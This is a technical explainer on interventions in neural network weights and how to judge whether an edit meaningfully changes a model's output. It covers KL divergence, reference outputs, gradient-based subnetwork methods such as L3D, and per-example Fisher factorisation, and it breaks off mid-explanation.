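# Changing a neural network's output by editing its parameters, and deciding when the change is meaningful

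## What it means to intervene on a network's parameters

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. They determine how the network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error on example data, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. A parameter-space intervention is a deliberate change to a trained network's weights, made to observe or control its output.

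People make such changes for different reasons. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, researchers shift or remove part of the weights to learn what that part does. Engineers prune weights so that a model needs fewer resources to run, or edit them to correct a fact or suppress a behaviour. In both cases, a large change to the weights can leave the output the same, while a tiny one can ruin it, so neither the size of an edit nor a change in the output is enough to show that the edit affected anything of interest.

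### The parameter vector and two operations on it

Software stores a network's weights as a set of matrices, but it is often simpler to write them as one long list, the vector W. The small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 67 million parameters, so the trained model is a single point in a space of 67 million dimensions. The model's output on input x is f(x, W). In ordinary use, x varies while W stays fixed.

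One way to intervene is to pick a parameter direction v, which has one entry per weight, and a step size δ, then compute f(x, W + δv). Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use this form in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, and give v a length of one so that δ alone sets the distance. Their method is as likely to return −v as v, so the investigator has to test the direction to learn which sign strengthens a behaviour and which weakens it.

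The other way is ablation, which removes part of the weights. Suppose W is a sum of components, W = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ. The investigator multiplies one of them by a mask m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 nothing changes, at m = 0 the component is gone, and values in between remove it partially. (Some investigators substitute a baseline, such as an average value, instead of zero.) Algebraically, this is also a move through parameter space, since scaling θ₁ by m gives W − (1 − m)θ₁. But the component sets the direction of the move and gives it a natural stopping point at m = 0, which a freely chosen direction lacks.

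The result of an ablation depends on what else the investigator has removed. If two components push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. An investigator who tried only removing both would wrongly conclude that neither is necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that unimportant components be removable in any combination.

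### Rank

Most of a network's weights are in matrices that multiply one layer's activations to help produce the next layer's. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, b aᵀ, and it turns activations h into b(a·h). The dot product a·h is a number that measures how far h points along a, so the output is always a multiple of b. Researchers therefore call a the direction the matrix reads and b the direction it writes.

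If a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, −1), activations h = (1, 0) give a·h = 0.6 and an output of (0.6, −0.6). Activations of (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles to a, so the output is zero. For any activations, this matrix's output is a multiple of (1, −1).

That restriction makes rank-one matrices convenient pieces for taking a network apart. They also take few numbers to specify. A 768 by 3,072 matrix, the size used in the 67-million-parameter model's feedforward layers, has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers. Such a piece, called a subcomponent, counts as a full parameter direction once every other entry of the parameter vector is set to zero. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one pieces, in infinitely many ways, and a decomposition can use more than r. For example, Chrisman and colleagues studied a toy network that passes five input features through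 two hidden units. They split it into five rank-one subnetworks, one per feature, although its matrices have rank two at most.

### How a weight edit differs from a new prompt or an activation edit

Changing the prompt changes the input x but not the function. Changing activations overwrites or shifts intermediate values while the network runs, and the effect lasts only as long as someone keeps intervening. A weight edit changes the function, so it applies to every input from then on. Activation and weight edits overlap, because adding the same vector to a layer's activations on every run is equivalent to editing that layer's bias, which is a set of weights. The case for working with weights is mostly that it helps explain the network. Activations show which features a network has extracted from an input, as Chrisman and colleagues argue, but reveal little about the mechanism that extracted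 them.

Although a weight edit is present on every input, it makes a difference only where those weights matter. A network with three weights is small enough to check by hand. Let W = (2, 1, 3) and

f(x, W) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 1x₂),

where ReLU is a common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Let v = (0, 1, 0), so that moving along v changes only the second weight.

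| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original output | Output at δ = 0.5 | Output at δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

On the input (1, 0), the second weight multiplies a zero, so no step along v changes the output. On (0, 1), the output changes immediately. On (−1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the neuron is inactive and the edit has no effect on the output until δ passes 1. A small step can therefore leave the output unchanged even when a larger step in the same direction changes it.

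Chrisman and colleagues found the same selectivity in their five-feature toy network. They generated 1,000 inputs and moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time. This mainly changed the outputs of the matching feature, with a small effect on features whose internal representations overlapped with it. A language model has no known right answer to check against, as the toy network does, but the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of a language model is used at a time. Of about 10,000 subcomponents in active use across their model, an average of 205, or 2.1%, had any predicted importance at a given position in the text. That figure is approximate, because when they ran the model on those subcomponents alone, its prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.71 to 2.94, so some of what they left out contributed to the model's predictions.

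Targeted editing depends on selectivity. *Paper Summary*, a short account of the same research by Goodfire, the company that conducted it, describes a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". The researchers edited it to output the vector for the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model predicted shocked faces for all emoticons.

### Why the size of an edit says little about its effect

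The distance an edit moves the parameters doesn't determine how much the output changes. In the three-weight network, changing W = (2, 1, 3) to (200, 100, 0.03) makes the weights into the neuron a hundred times larger and the weight out of it a hundred times smaller. The parameter vector moves a distance of about 221, but the output stays the same for every input. Setting the third weight of the original W to zero moves the vector a distance of only 3 and makes the output zero for every input.

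Researchers call a network degenerate when many settings of its parameters give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that leave the function unchanged. The rescaling just shown is exact for ReLU but fails for tanh, a smoother activation function that allows a sign flip instead. In any standard feedforward network, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. A ReLU layer with d neurons therefore has d free scaling factors and d! equivalent orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). In a language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, some matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and its partner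 by the inverse doesn't change the output.

These symmetries hold on all inputs. Other directions are free only on some data, and an investigator can easily mistake them for universal ones. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one activation in a layer always equals the sum of two others on the training data. Shifting weight among the three then has no effect on the output for those data. Each such dependence creates one free direction for every neuron in the next layer. On an unfamiliar input the dependence may not hold, and then the "free" weights do affect the output. Weight decay, a training technique that penalises large weights, limits this effect because it tends to shrink these weights. *Parameter decomposition* also looks for directions that are free on some inputs and not on others.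 *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that finds them without first sorting the inputs into groups.

Trained models show that distance in weights and difference in behaviour are only loosely linked. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models trained on one number-theory task were far apart in weight space, yet pairs of them agreed on average on 99.2% of test predictions. By contrast, in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set just one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. When they zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

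Besides differing in weight size, the two groups in that experiment involve different models, and earlier work had located the damaging weights by the activation spikes they cause. So the experiment does not isolate why some weights are critical, but it does show that magnitude alone is not enough to identify them. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, though of shifts in activations instead of weights. It paired two kinds of shift that matched in size to within 10%. In the language model Mistral, one kind changed the output distribution at least twice as much as the other in 24.1% of pairs, and about 17 times as much in the most extreme case. For small weight changes, the Fisher information provides a measure of size that accounts for the output, and it is most useful when an investigator has to choose δ.

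### Two measures of difference between outputs

If distance in weights is a poor guide, the comparison has to be between outputs. Mean squared error suits outputs that are plain numbers. It is the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For outputs that are probabilities the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where P and Q are the two distributions and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The value is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

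Suppose that a model gives two candidate words the probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1), and after an edit gives them Q = (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence from the original to the edited output is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

With the order reversed, KL(Q‖P) is 0.311 nats, so readers need to know which distribution came first to interpret a reported KL divergence. The mean squared error is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09 in either order.

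One input is rarely enough to measure the effect of an edit, so investigators average over many. *DV-Lens* (2026) defines the effect of altered weights as the mean of KL(original‖altered) over inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) proposed a "behavioral loss", the squared difference between original and altered outputs averaged over a dataset, and suggested that KL divergence suits language models better. Both measures compare the edited network's outputs with the original network's, but other reference outputs are possible. Comparing outputs directly is stricter than comparing error rates, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

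### Whether the output changed, how it changed, and whether that matters

A divergence above zero shows that the output changed, provided it exceeds the divergence that would appear without an edit. Investigators often also treat it as evidence that the edit did what they intended or that the change is important, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

KL divergence doesn't show whether an edit changed the output in the intended direction. It would also be positive if an edit meant to make a model more polite had made it ruder. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, shows how misleading a summary score can be. She pruned GPT-2, an early language model, and tested it on sentences where the right continuation is one of two names already mentioned. She also measured perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts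 text. Removing the 30% of feedforward neurons with the smallest weights did less harm by this measure than removing attention heads at random (a perplexity of 74.6 against 140.1). Yet the model with pruned neurons chose the correct name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. All 26 attention heads known to handle the task were still in place, but the contributions of those that promote the right name had changed sign.

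How much an edit matters depends on what the model is used for. In the two-word example above, the edit moved the output by 0.226 nats. A system that always picks the most likely word would behave exactly as before, but one that samples words in proportion to their probability would choose the second word four times as often. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar difference when they zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which makes it useless for writing text. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because the most likely of four fixed answers can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot.

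## Choosing the reference output and the measure of difference

Suppose a model chooses among three words with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). One weight edit changes these to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and another changes them to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). KL(original‖edited) is 0.097 nats for the first edit and 0.045 for the second, so by this measure the first changed the output about twice as much. But the two numbers don't show that the first edit raised the second word's probability while the other lowered it.

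A separate reference output supplies the direction. Let the reference be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which strongly favours the second word. Before any edit, KL(reference‖output) is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = −0.195 + 1.109 + 0 = 0.914 nats.

The first edit lowers this to 0.394, moving the output towards the reference, and the second raises it to 1.456, moving the output away.

For very small edits, KL divergence from the original output is even less informative. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the first word to the second, or from the second to the first, produces a divergence of about 0.0003 nats from the original. But one of these shifts lowers the divergence from the reference by 0.038 nats, while the other raises it by 0.040. Divergence from the original is at its minimum when there is no edit, so its slope there is zero along every parameter direction.

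KL divergence from the unmodified model has zero gradient at that model, which is a problem for methods that rely on gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses gradients to estimate which connections in a network matter for a task. With this KL divergence every estimate would be zero, so its experiments use task-specific measures. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, kept KL divergence but took the gradients at blends of two inputs, where they are not zero. A search for parameter directions also needs either a separate reference or a second-order quantity such as the Fisher information.

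### References for a search without a target

Chrisman and colleagues wanted to find parameter directions without first deciding which behaviour to look for. They needed a neutral reference typical of the model's outputs, and they considered three candidates.

A uniform output gives every entry the same value. It doesn't depend on the training data, and it was expected to favour subnetworks that affect unusually high or low outputs. Moving a language model's output towards uniform would simply make the model less confident.

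The mean output over the training data, or a batch of it, reflects the data, but averaging can destroy the relationships between the output's entries. If a model assigns nearly 100% probability to "he" on half its inputs and to "she" on the other half, the mean gives each word about 50%, an output the model never produces.

Chrisman and colleagues' third candidate for the reference was the model's output on another randomly chosen sample. This is always a real model output, but it varies so much between draws that training might converge slowly. They chose it as the most principled and least biased of the three, but say they did not test the choice rigorously. In early prototypes on toy models, all three references seemed to give reasonable results, and the slow convergence they had feared did not appear.

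A random reference has no meaning of its own. If the input is "Once upon a" and the reference comes from a sentence that continues with "hospital", moving towards the reference is unlikely to improve the output. Chrisman and colleagues therefore average a subnetwork's effect on an input over many references. They also hope that using varied references will average out irregularities in how the divergence changes across parameter space. They call a change "meaningful" if it moves the output closer to or further from a reference, and they set no numerical cut-off.

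### References for a chosen behaviour

An investigator who already has a behaviour in mind can choose a more informative reference. Chrisman and colleagues suggest using either the model's output on a sample chosen to contrast with the original sample or a different model's output on the original sample, but they did not test either option.

Contrasting samples are standard in activation patching, where a researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a verb such as "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The prompts differ only in whether the subject is plural or singular. In an experiment that edits weights, the output on the second prompt could be the reference for the first. If an edit moved the first output towards that reference, it would mean that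 the network was treating the subject as singular.

The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these two can reveal components that distinguish the people, but not those that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries. They recommend trying a range of contrasting prompts.

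A contrast also provides a scale. Hanna and colleagues score a circuit, the part of a network thought to carry out a task, so that 0 means performance on the contrasting prompts and 1 means the full model's performance on the original ones. Weight edits can be scored similarly, by the share of the original divergence from the reference that they remove. In the three-word example, the first edit removes 57% of the divergence and the second increases it by 59%. This kind of score becomes unreliable when the two ends of the scale are nearly equal, because a trivial change then becomes a huge percentage. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, marks the score as invalid in that case.

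A desired answer can also be the reference. The reference then gives one word a probability of 1 and all others 0, and KL(reference‖output) is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for that word. This is the loss that language models usually minimise in training. KL(output‖reference) is infinite, because the model gives some probability to words that have zero probability in the reference. Using a single desired answer also counts every acceptable alternative as wrong. Hanna and colleagues avoid this in a task where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". They subtract the total probability of the invalid two-digit endings from that of the valid ones.

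When the reference is another model's output on the same input, any difference must come from the weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses this approach with an adapter, a set of additional weights that fine-tuning attaches to a model. It takes the output of the model with the adapter at full strength as the reference and measures its KL divergence from the output of the same model with the adapter's contributions scaled by a factor β, averaged over the relevant positions in the text. At β = 1 the two models are identical, so the divergence is zero. This reference reflects everything the adapter does. If fine-tuning made a model more polite and more verbose, an edit that only lengthened its answers would still move it closer to the reference.

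### Signed and unsigned change

A reference lets investigators give each change a sign, but they don't always keep it. Chrisman and colleagues take the absolute value of a subnetwork's effect on the divergence before averaging over references. Otherwise, a subnetwork that moved an output towards one random reference and away from another could appear to have no effect. The score measures how strongly a subnetwork affects the output for an input, but not in which direction.

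When the reference output represents a specific behaviour, a signed average can hide real effects because changes in opposite directions cancel. If an edit moves the output 0.5 nats towards the reference on half the inputs and 0.5 nats away on the other half, the signed average is zero and the unsigned average is 0.5 nats. From the two averages together, we can see that the edit has a strong but inconsistent effect.

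Circuit researchers have met the same problem with components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half the helpful components can appear to match the full model if it also leaves out all the harmful ones. KL divergence from the full model reduces this risk because it counts deviations in either direction, though it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

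*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports two scores. The first rewards methods for finding components that improve performance, which suits an investigator who wants to know what supports a behaviour. The second rewards them for finding components with any strong effect, which suits an investigator who wants to explain the whole computation, including unwanted behaviour. The best value for the second score is zero, which means that the circuit favours the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

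### What each measure registers

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of reference. The table shows several measures for the two edits above and for a third, which moves most of the first word's probability to the third word. The reference is still (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

| Measure | Original (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Edit 1 (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Edit 2 (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Edit 3 (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
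| KL(original‖output) | 0 | 0.097 | 0.045 | 1.168 |
| KL(reference‖output) | 0.914 | 0.394 | 1.456 | 0.914 |
| KL(output‖reference) | 1.085 | 0.527 | 1.456 | 1.085 |
| Logit difference, second word minus first | −1.25 | −0.22 | −2.08 | 0.69 |
| Probability of second word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Task loss if second word is correct | 1.61 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Most likely word | First | First | First | Third |

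Edit 3 changes the output far more than the other edits do, but the output's divergence from the reference is exactly the same as before the edit, whichever order the two distributions are compared in. Task loss and the probability of the second word don't change either. An investigator who recorded only the change in divergence from the reference would conclude that the edit did nothing, so the distance from the original output is worth recording too.

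The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence determines which changes count most. Suppose an edit raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 10% and scales the others down proportionally. KL(original‖edited) is 0.100 nats, but KL(edited‖original) is 0.367. If the edit instead lowers the word from 10% to 0.1%, the two values swap. KL(original‖edited) is therefore better for detecting outputs that the edit suppressed, and KL(edited‖original) for detecting new ones.

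The order of the two outputs in the KL divergence matters less when the difference between them is small. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) shows that, for small changes, a family of divergences that includes KL in both orders has the same form up to a constant factor. An investigator can therefore use either order to measure a small edit's distance from the original output, but the order can still matter if the reference is distant, however small the edit.

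KL divergence doesn't require the investigator to choose a right and a wrong word. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends it for questions with several acceptable answers, where a comparison of two words is poorly defined. KL divergence can be unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports this problem in a model that had become nearly deterministic after reinforcement learning. Large KL values there could partly reflect the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, so the paper relies on a gradient-based measure instead.

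**Logit difference.** A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it shows which word is more likely and by how much. It doesn't change when both logits rise by the same amount. For example, if the task is to choose between "Mary" and "John", a component that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on it.

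Edit 3 shows the weakness of the logit difference. It rises by 1.95, the largest gain in the table, although the second word is no more likely than before. The entire gain comes from the first word becoming less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such false positives and advise checking the two answers separately.

**Probability and task loss.** Probability is easy to interpret, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it started. Probability is also poor at showing that a component makes an already unlikely answer even less likely. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) argues that probabilities show how an answer compares with all the other words and allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales. Task loss is logarithmic, so it still registers a fall in probability from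 1% to 0.1%, but it levels off once the model is nearly certain of the right answer. It also doesn't measure how probability shifts among the wrong answers.

**Accuracy and scored behaviour.** Accuracy depends only on the most likely word, so it does not detect Edits 1 and 2. A behaviour such as politeness has no single right word, but an investigator can have a person or a classifier score the edited model's whole replies. This comes closest to measuring what the investigator cares about. Like accuracy, though, a yes-or-no score may not change with many small contributions, and the investigator may then attribute the whole effect to the one that crosses the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for exploring a model and consider discrete ones better suited to confirming a result.

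### Evidence that the choice changes the findings

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They used GPT-2 on the two-name task that Faumi later used for pruned models. They altered a name in the prompt so that the model no longer favoured the right answer, then restored one attention head at a time to its original output. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Earlier research had identified two heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda detected both with logit difference and KL divergence, but only one with probability. The altered prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so a head had to lower it by 0.027, almost to zero, to be detected.

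In a second experiment, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the choice of measure affected where a larger GPT-2 model seemed to process the fact. The effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. An investigator would therefore report a clear location using probability, but at most a weak one using logit difference.

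Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and also consider KL divergence reasonable. But no measure is sufficient by itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who found a different part of the circuit for the two-name task with each combination of measure and patching method, but did not find the whole circuit with any of them.

These experiments altered activations, so only some of their lessons apply to weights. The limits of probability still apply, because they depend only on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda's main argument for logits is harder to apply to weights. They point out that each component adds its contribution to a running total from which the model computes its logits, so effects on the logits roughly add up. But a change to an early layer's weights passes through many later layers before it affects the logits, and its effect need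 not grow in proportion to the edit.

The setting of *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) is closer to weight editing. The paper patches layers between a student model and a teacher model and compares measures for choosing which layers to patch. Perplexity and KL divergence from the teacher both worked much better than the similarity of last-layer activations. Perplexity came close to KL divergence on classification tasks, but KL divergence gave the most consistent results across models, especially for generating text. This supports using KL divergence when the goal is to imitate another model in full, but it is weaker evidence for edits aimed at one behaviour.

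Using several measures at once helps, but they can all be wrong together. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, then checked on new prompts which circuit more often gave the intact model's answers (on one task, a valid answer). The worse circuit scored better on KL divergence in 18.0% of pairs, on logit difference in 16.4% and on difference in probabilities in 17.6%. These errors were usually small. With KL divergence, the wrongly favored circuit was on average one to two percentage points worse than the other, depending on the method that had found it.

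Some disagreement is unavoidable because probabilities and answers need not change together, but the test itself also caused some of it. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the signals they had replaced. KL divergence then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 cases. Across three ways of replacing signals, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda regard agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any one measure alone, but measures computed from the same disrupted run can share its errors. Removing components from the weights carries a similar risk because the remaining components then receive inputs they would not receive in the intact model.

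## Finding directions from gradients and Fisher information

A model with millions of weights has too many parameter directions to try one at a time, so researchers use gradients to narrow the search. The gradient of a divergence with respect to the weights has one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the divergence changes as that weight increases, and a single backward pass computes them all.

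A gradient is a direction in parameter space, but it is computed for one input and mixes everything the network does with that input. To isolate one piece of behaviour, researchers collect gradients from many inputs and look for directions that recur. Chrisman and colleagues take the gradient of the divergence from a separate reference output. Others start from the Fisher information, which does not require a reference output.

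### How L3D turns gradients into subnetworks

Chrisman and colleagues call their method Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, or L3D. They assume that many parameter directions have no effect on any given input, so a handful should be enough to rebuild that input's gradient. They train two matrices. An encoder, V_in, converts a gradient into one number per subnetwork, and a decoder, V_out, converts those numbers back into a gradient. Each column of the decoder is a parameter direction, and these columns are the subnetworks. Training repeats the following steps on small batches of inputs:

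1. Pair each input x with another input chosen at random, and use the model's output on the second one as the reference output y.
2. Compute g, the gradient with respect to the weights of the divergence between f(x, W) and y.
3. Multiply g by V_in to get one number per subnetwork.
4. Keep the 10% of these numbers that are largest in absolute value across the batch, and set the rest to zero.
5. Multiply the result by V_out to get a reconstructed gradient ĝ.
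6. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖, then rescale each column of V_out to length one.

The model's own weights stay fixed. Since the 10% limit applies to the whole batch, one input can use several subnetworks while another uses none.

The three-weight network from earlier, f(x, W) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + 1x₂), illustrates the reconstruction. It outputs 6 on the input (1, 0) and 3 on (0, 1). If each output serves as the other input's reference, and squared error is the divergence, the two gradients are (18, 0, 12) and (0, −18, −6). Two subnetworks with directions (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) each reconstruct one gradient exactly. The input (1, 1) uses both mechanisms. With a reference output of 3, its gradient is (36, 36, 36), and the better subnetwork alone leaves an error of 60% of the gradient's length.

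Training a full-sized direction for every subnetwork would take a huge amount of compute, so L3D restricts each direction to low rank. It uses a Tucker decomposition, which represents a large array of weights as a small core array multiplied by a matrix along each dimension.

After training, the encoder shows which inputs a subnetwork matters for. The impact of subnetwork v_k on input x is

I(x, v_k) = average over references y of |a_k · ∇_W D(f(x, W), y)|,

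where a_k is the encoder's row for that subnetwork and D is the divergence. This is only a reading from the gradient, taken without moving the weights. It isn't exactly the slope of the divergence along v_k either, because training sets the encoder row and the decoder column separately. To see what the subnetwork does, the investigator has to compute f(x, W + δv_k) for some step size δ and compare it with f(x, W).

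### Tests on networks with known answers

Chrisman and colleagues first tried L3D on toy networks whose subnetworks they could work out in advance, then on one block from each of two pretrained models. The reconstruction error is the length of the unexplained part of the gradient divided by the length of the whole gradient.

| Network | Subnetworks | Rank of each | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
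| Superposition (5 inputs) | 5 | 1 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition (10 inputs) | 10 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Squaring (5 inputs) | 5 | 2 | 32% |
| TinyStories-8M, one attention block | 100 | About a tenth of full size | 40% |
| MobileNetV3-small, one convolutional block | 100 | About a tenth of full size | 23% |

The five-feature network from earlier is called the superposition network because its features share two hidden units. It has one subnetwork per feature, and the directions in which these subnetworks read the input were almost parallel to the network's own. Chrisman and colleagues relate the 19% error to interference between features when several are active in the same input. They expect less interference in larger networks, which have room for more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

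In that network each weight serves a single feature, which is unlikely in a real model. The circuit superposition network is harder because its subnetworks share weights. Its outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, with random coefficients between 0 and 3, so every output depends on every input. L3D again found one subnetwork per input. The coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

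Another toy network, built to test subnetworks of higher rank, had 30 inputs in groups of five that were always active together, which should give six subnetworks of rank five. L3D found the groups, but rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so a good reconstruction doesn't establish a subnetwork's true rank. Training often got stuck unless L3D had spare subnetworks. When given eight, it left two unused.

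The squaring network computes the square of each input through four hidden layers, so its output responds to the weights much less regularly. L3D still found one subnetwork per input. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of the 32% error to the 10% limit, because 10% of five subnetworks is an average of only half a subnetwork per input. They used the same limit for every toy network, so comparing the errors doesn't reliably show which networks were harder to decompose.

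In the reported interventions on the superposition network, a step along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching feature, and a large enough step could switch off that feature's computation completely. In the squaring network, a step along one subnetwork strongly changed the matching output and had only minor effects on the others. Very large steps began to change the other outputs too, but still far less than the matching one. Moving along two subnetworks at once changed the two matching outputs mostly independently. Switching off a computation was less straightforward than in the superposition network.

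These interventions matter because L3D uses only the gradient at the original weights. In the three-weight network, the output for the input (−1, 1) changes only after a large step, so its gradient is zero whatever the reference, and its impact score is zero for every subnetwork. That score rules out an effect from small steps but not from large ones. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that local gradients may be a poor guide for some circuits. They suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large models have many more parameters than they need, which tends to make their behaviour change smoothly with the weights.

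### Two pretrained models

The first pretrained model, TinyStories-8M, is a small language model trained on simple children's stories. Chrisman and colleagues used 10,000 short texts to split one of its attention blocks into 100 subnetworks, then found the texts on which each subnetwork had the most impact. One subnetwork's top texts all end in "Once upon" and another's in "Thank". A third responds to unfinished stock phrases, such as "looked at each", where the expected next word is "other", and "shook his", where it is "head".

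Chrisman and colleagues also list the words whose logits changed fastest along each subnetwork. Even for "Once upon", a clear example, the list begins with "a" and "an" but continues with fragments such as "SEC" and "irled". They describe the ten subnetworks they discuss as cherry-picked, but they list the rest in an appendix and consider most of them interpretable.

The paper is inconsistent about which blocks were decomposed. The main text gives attention block 7 of TinyStories-8M and convolutional block 4 of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier. The appendix lists parameters from block 4 of the language model and block 7 of the classifier, so one of the two probably has the numbers swapped. The appendix is more likely to be right because it gives full parameter names, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

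A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret the directions. On MobileNet the error was lower (23% against 40%), but the subnetworks were harder to interpret. Some seemed to respond to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, and 40% of them were never used.

Chrisman and colleagues present both experiments as mainly qualitative. They used minimal compute and little tuning, and they chose the blocks, the number of subnetworks and the ranks more or less arbitrarily. They moved the weights of the toy networks, but for the pretrained models they report only top inputs and gradients, which give the rates at which logits begin to change. They did not test whether a step along the "Thank" subnetwork would change what the model predicts after "Thank" without changing its predictions on other text.

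### Factorising the Fisher information of each example

An earlier method made that test on language models much larger than TinyStories-8M. NPEFF (Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization; Matena and Raffel, 2023) starts by computing a separate Fisher information matrix, F(x), for each input x. It takes the gradient of the log-probability of each possible answer, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix, and averages these matrices, weighted by the answers' probabilities. F(x) shows which small weight changes would alter the model's output distribution on x. Because the average covers every possible answer, F(x) also reflects influences on answers the model didn't choose.

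They then look for a limited set of directions h₁, h₂, … that approximate all of these matrices at once:

F(xᵢ) ≈ cᵢ₁h₁h₁ᵀ + cᵢ₂h₂h₂ᵀ + …, with every coefficient cᵢⱼ zero or positive.

Matena and Raffel call these pieces components. This reference calls them factors because it uses "components" for pieces that sum to the model's weights, which these don't. The coefficient cᵢⱼ measures how much factor hⱼ matters for input i. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence on that input should grow with the sum over j of cᵢⱼ(hⱼ · Δ)². No coefficient is negative, so the factors' effects can't cancel in this sum.

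The inputs with the highest coefficients suggest what a factor is about. In a task that sorts questions by topic, the top inputs for one factor are all questions about how to lose weight quickly. Human evaluators saw a theme, or a possible one, in the top inputs of 78% of the factors they checked for this task, compared with 3% of randomly assembled groups of inputs. For a trivia task, the figures were 90% and 1%.

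A shared theme shows what a factor's top inputs have in common, not whether the weights along hⱼ matter especially for those inputs. To test this, Matena and Raffel move the weights along hⱼ and compute a ratio:

KL ratio = mean KL(original‖edited) on the factor's top inputs / mean KL(original‖edited) on random inputs.

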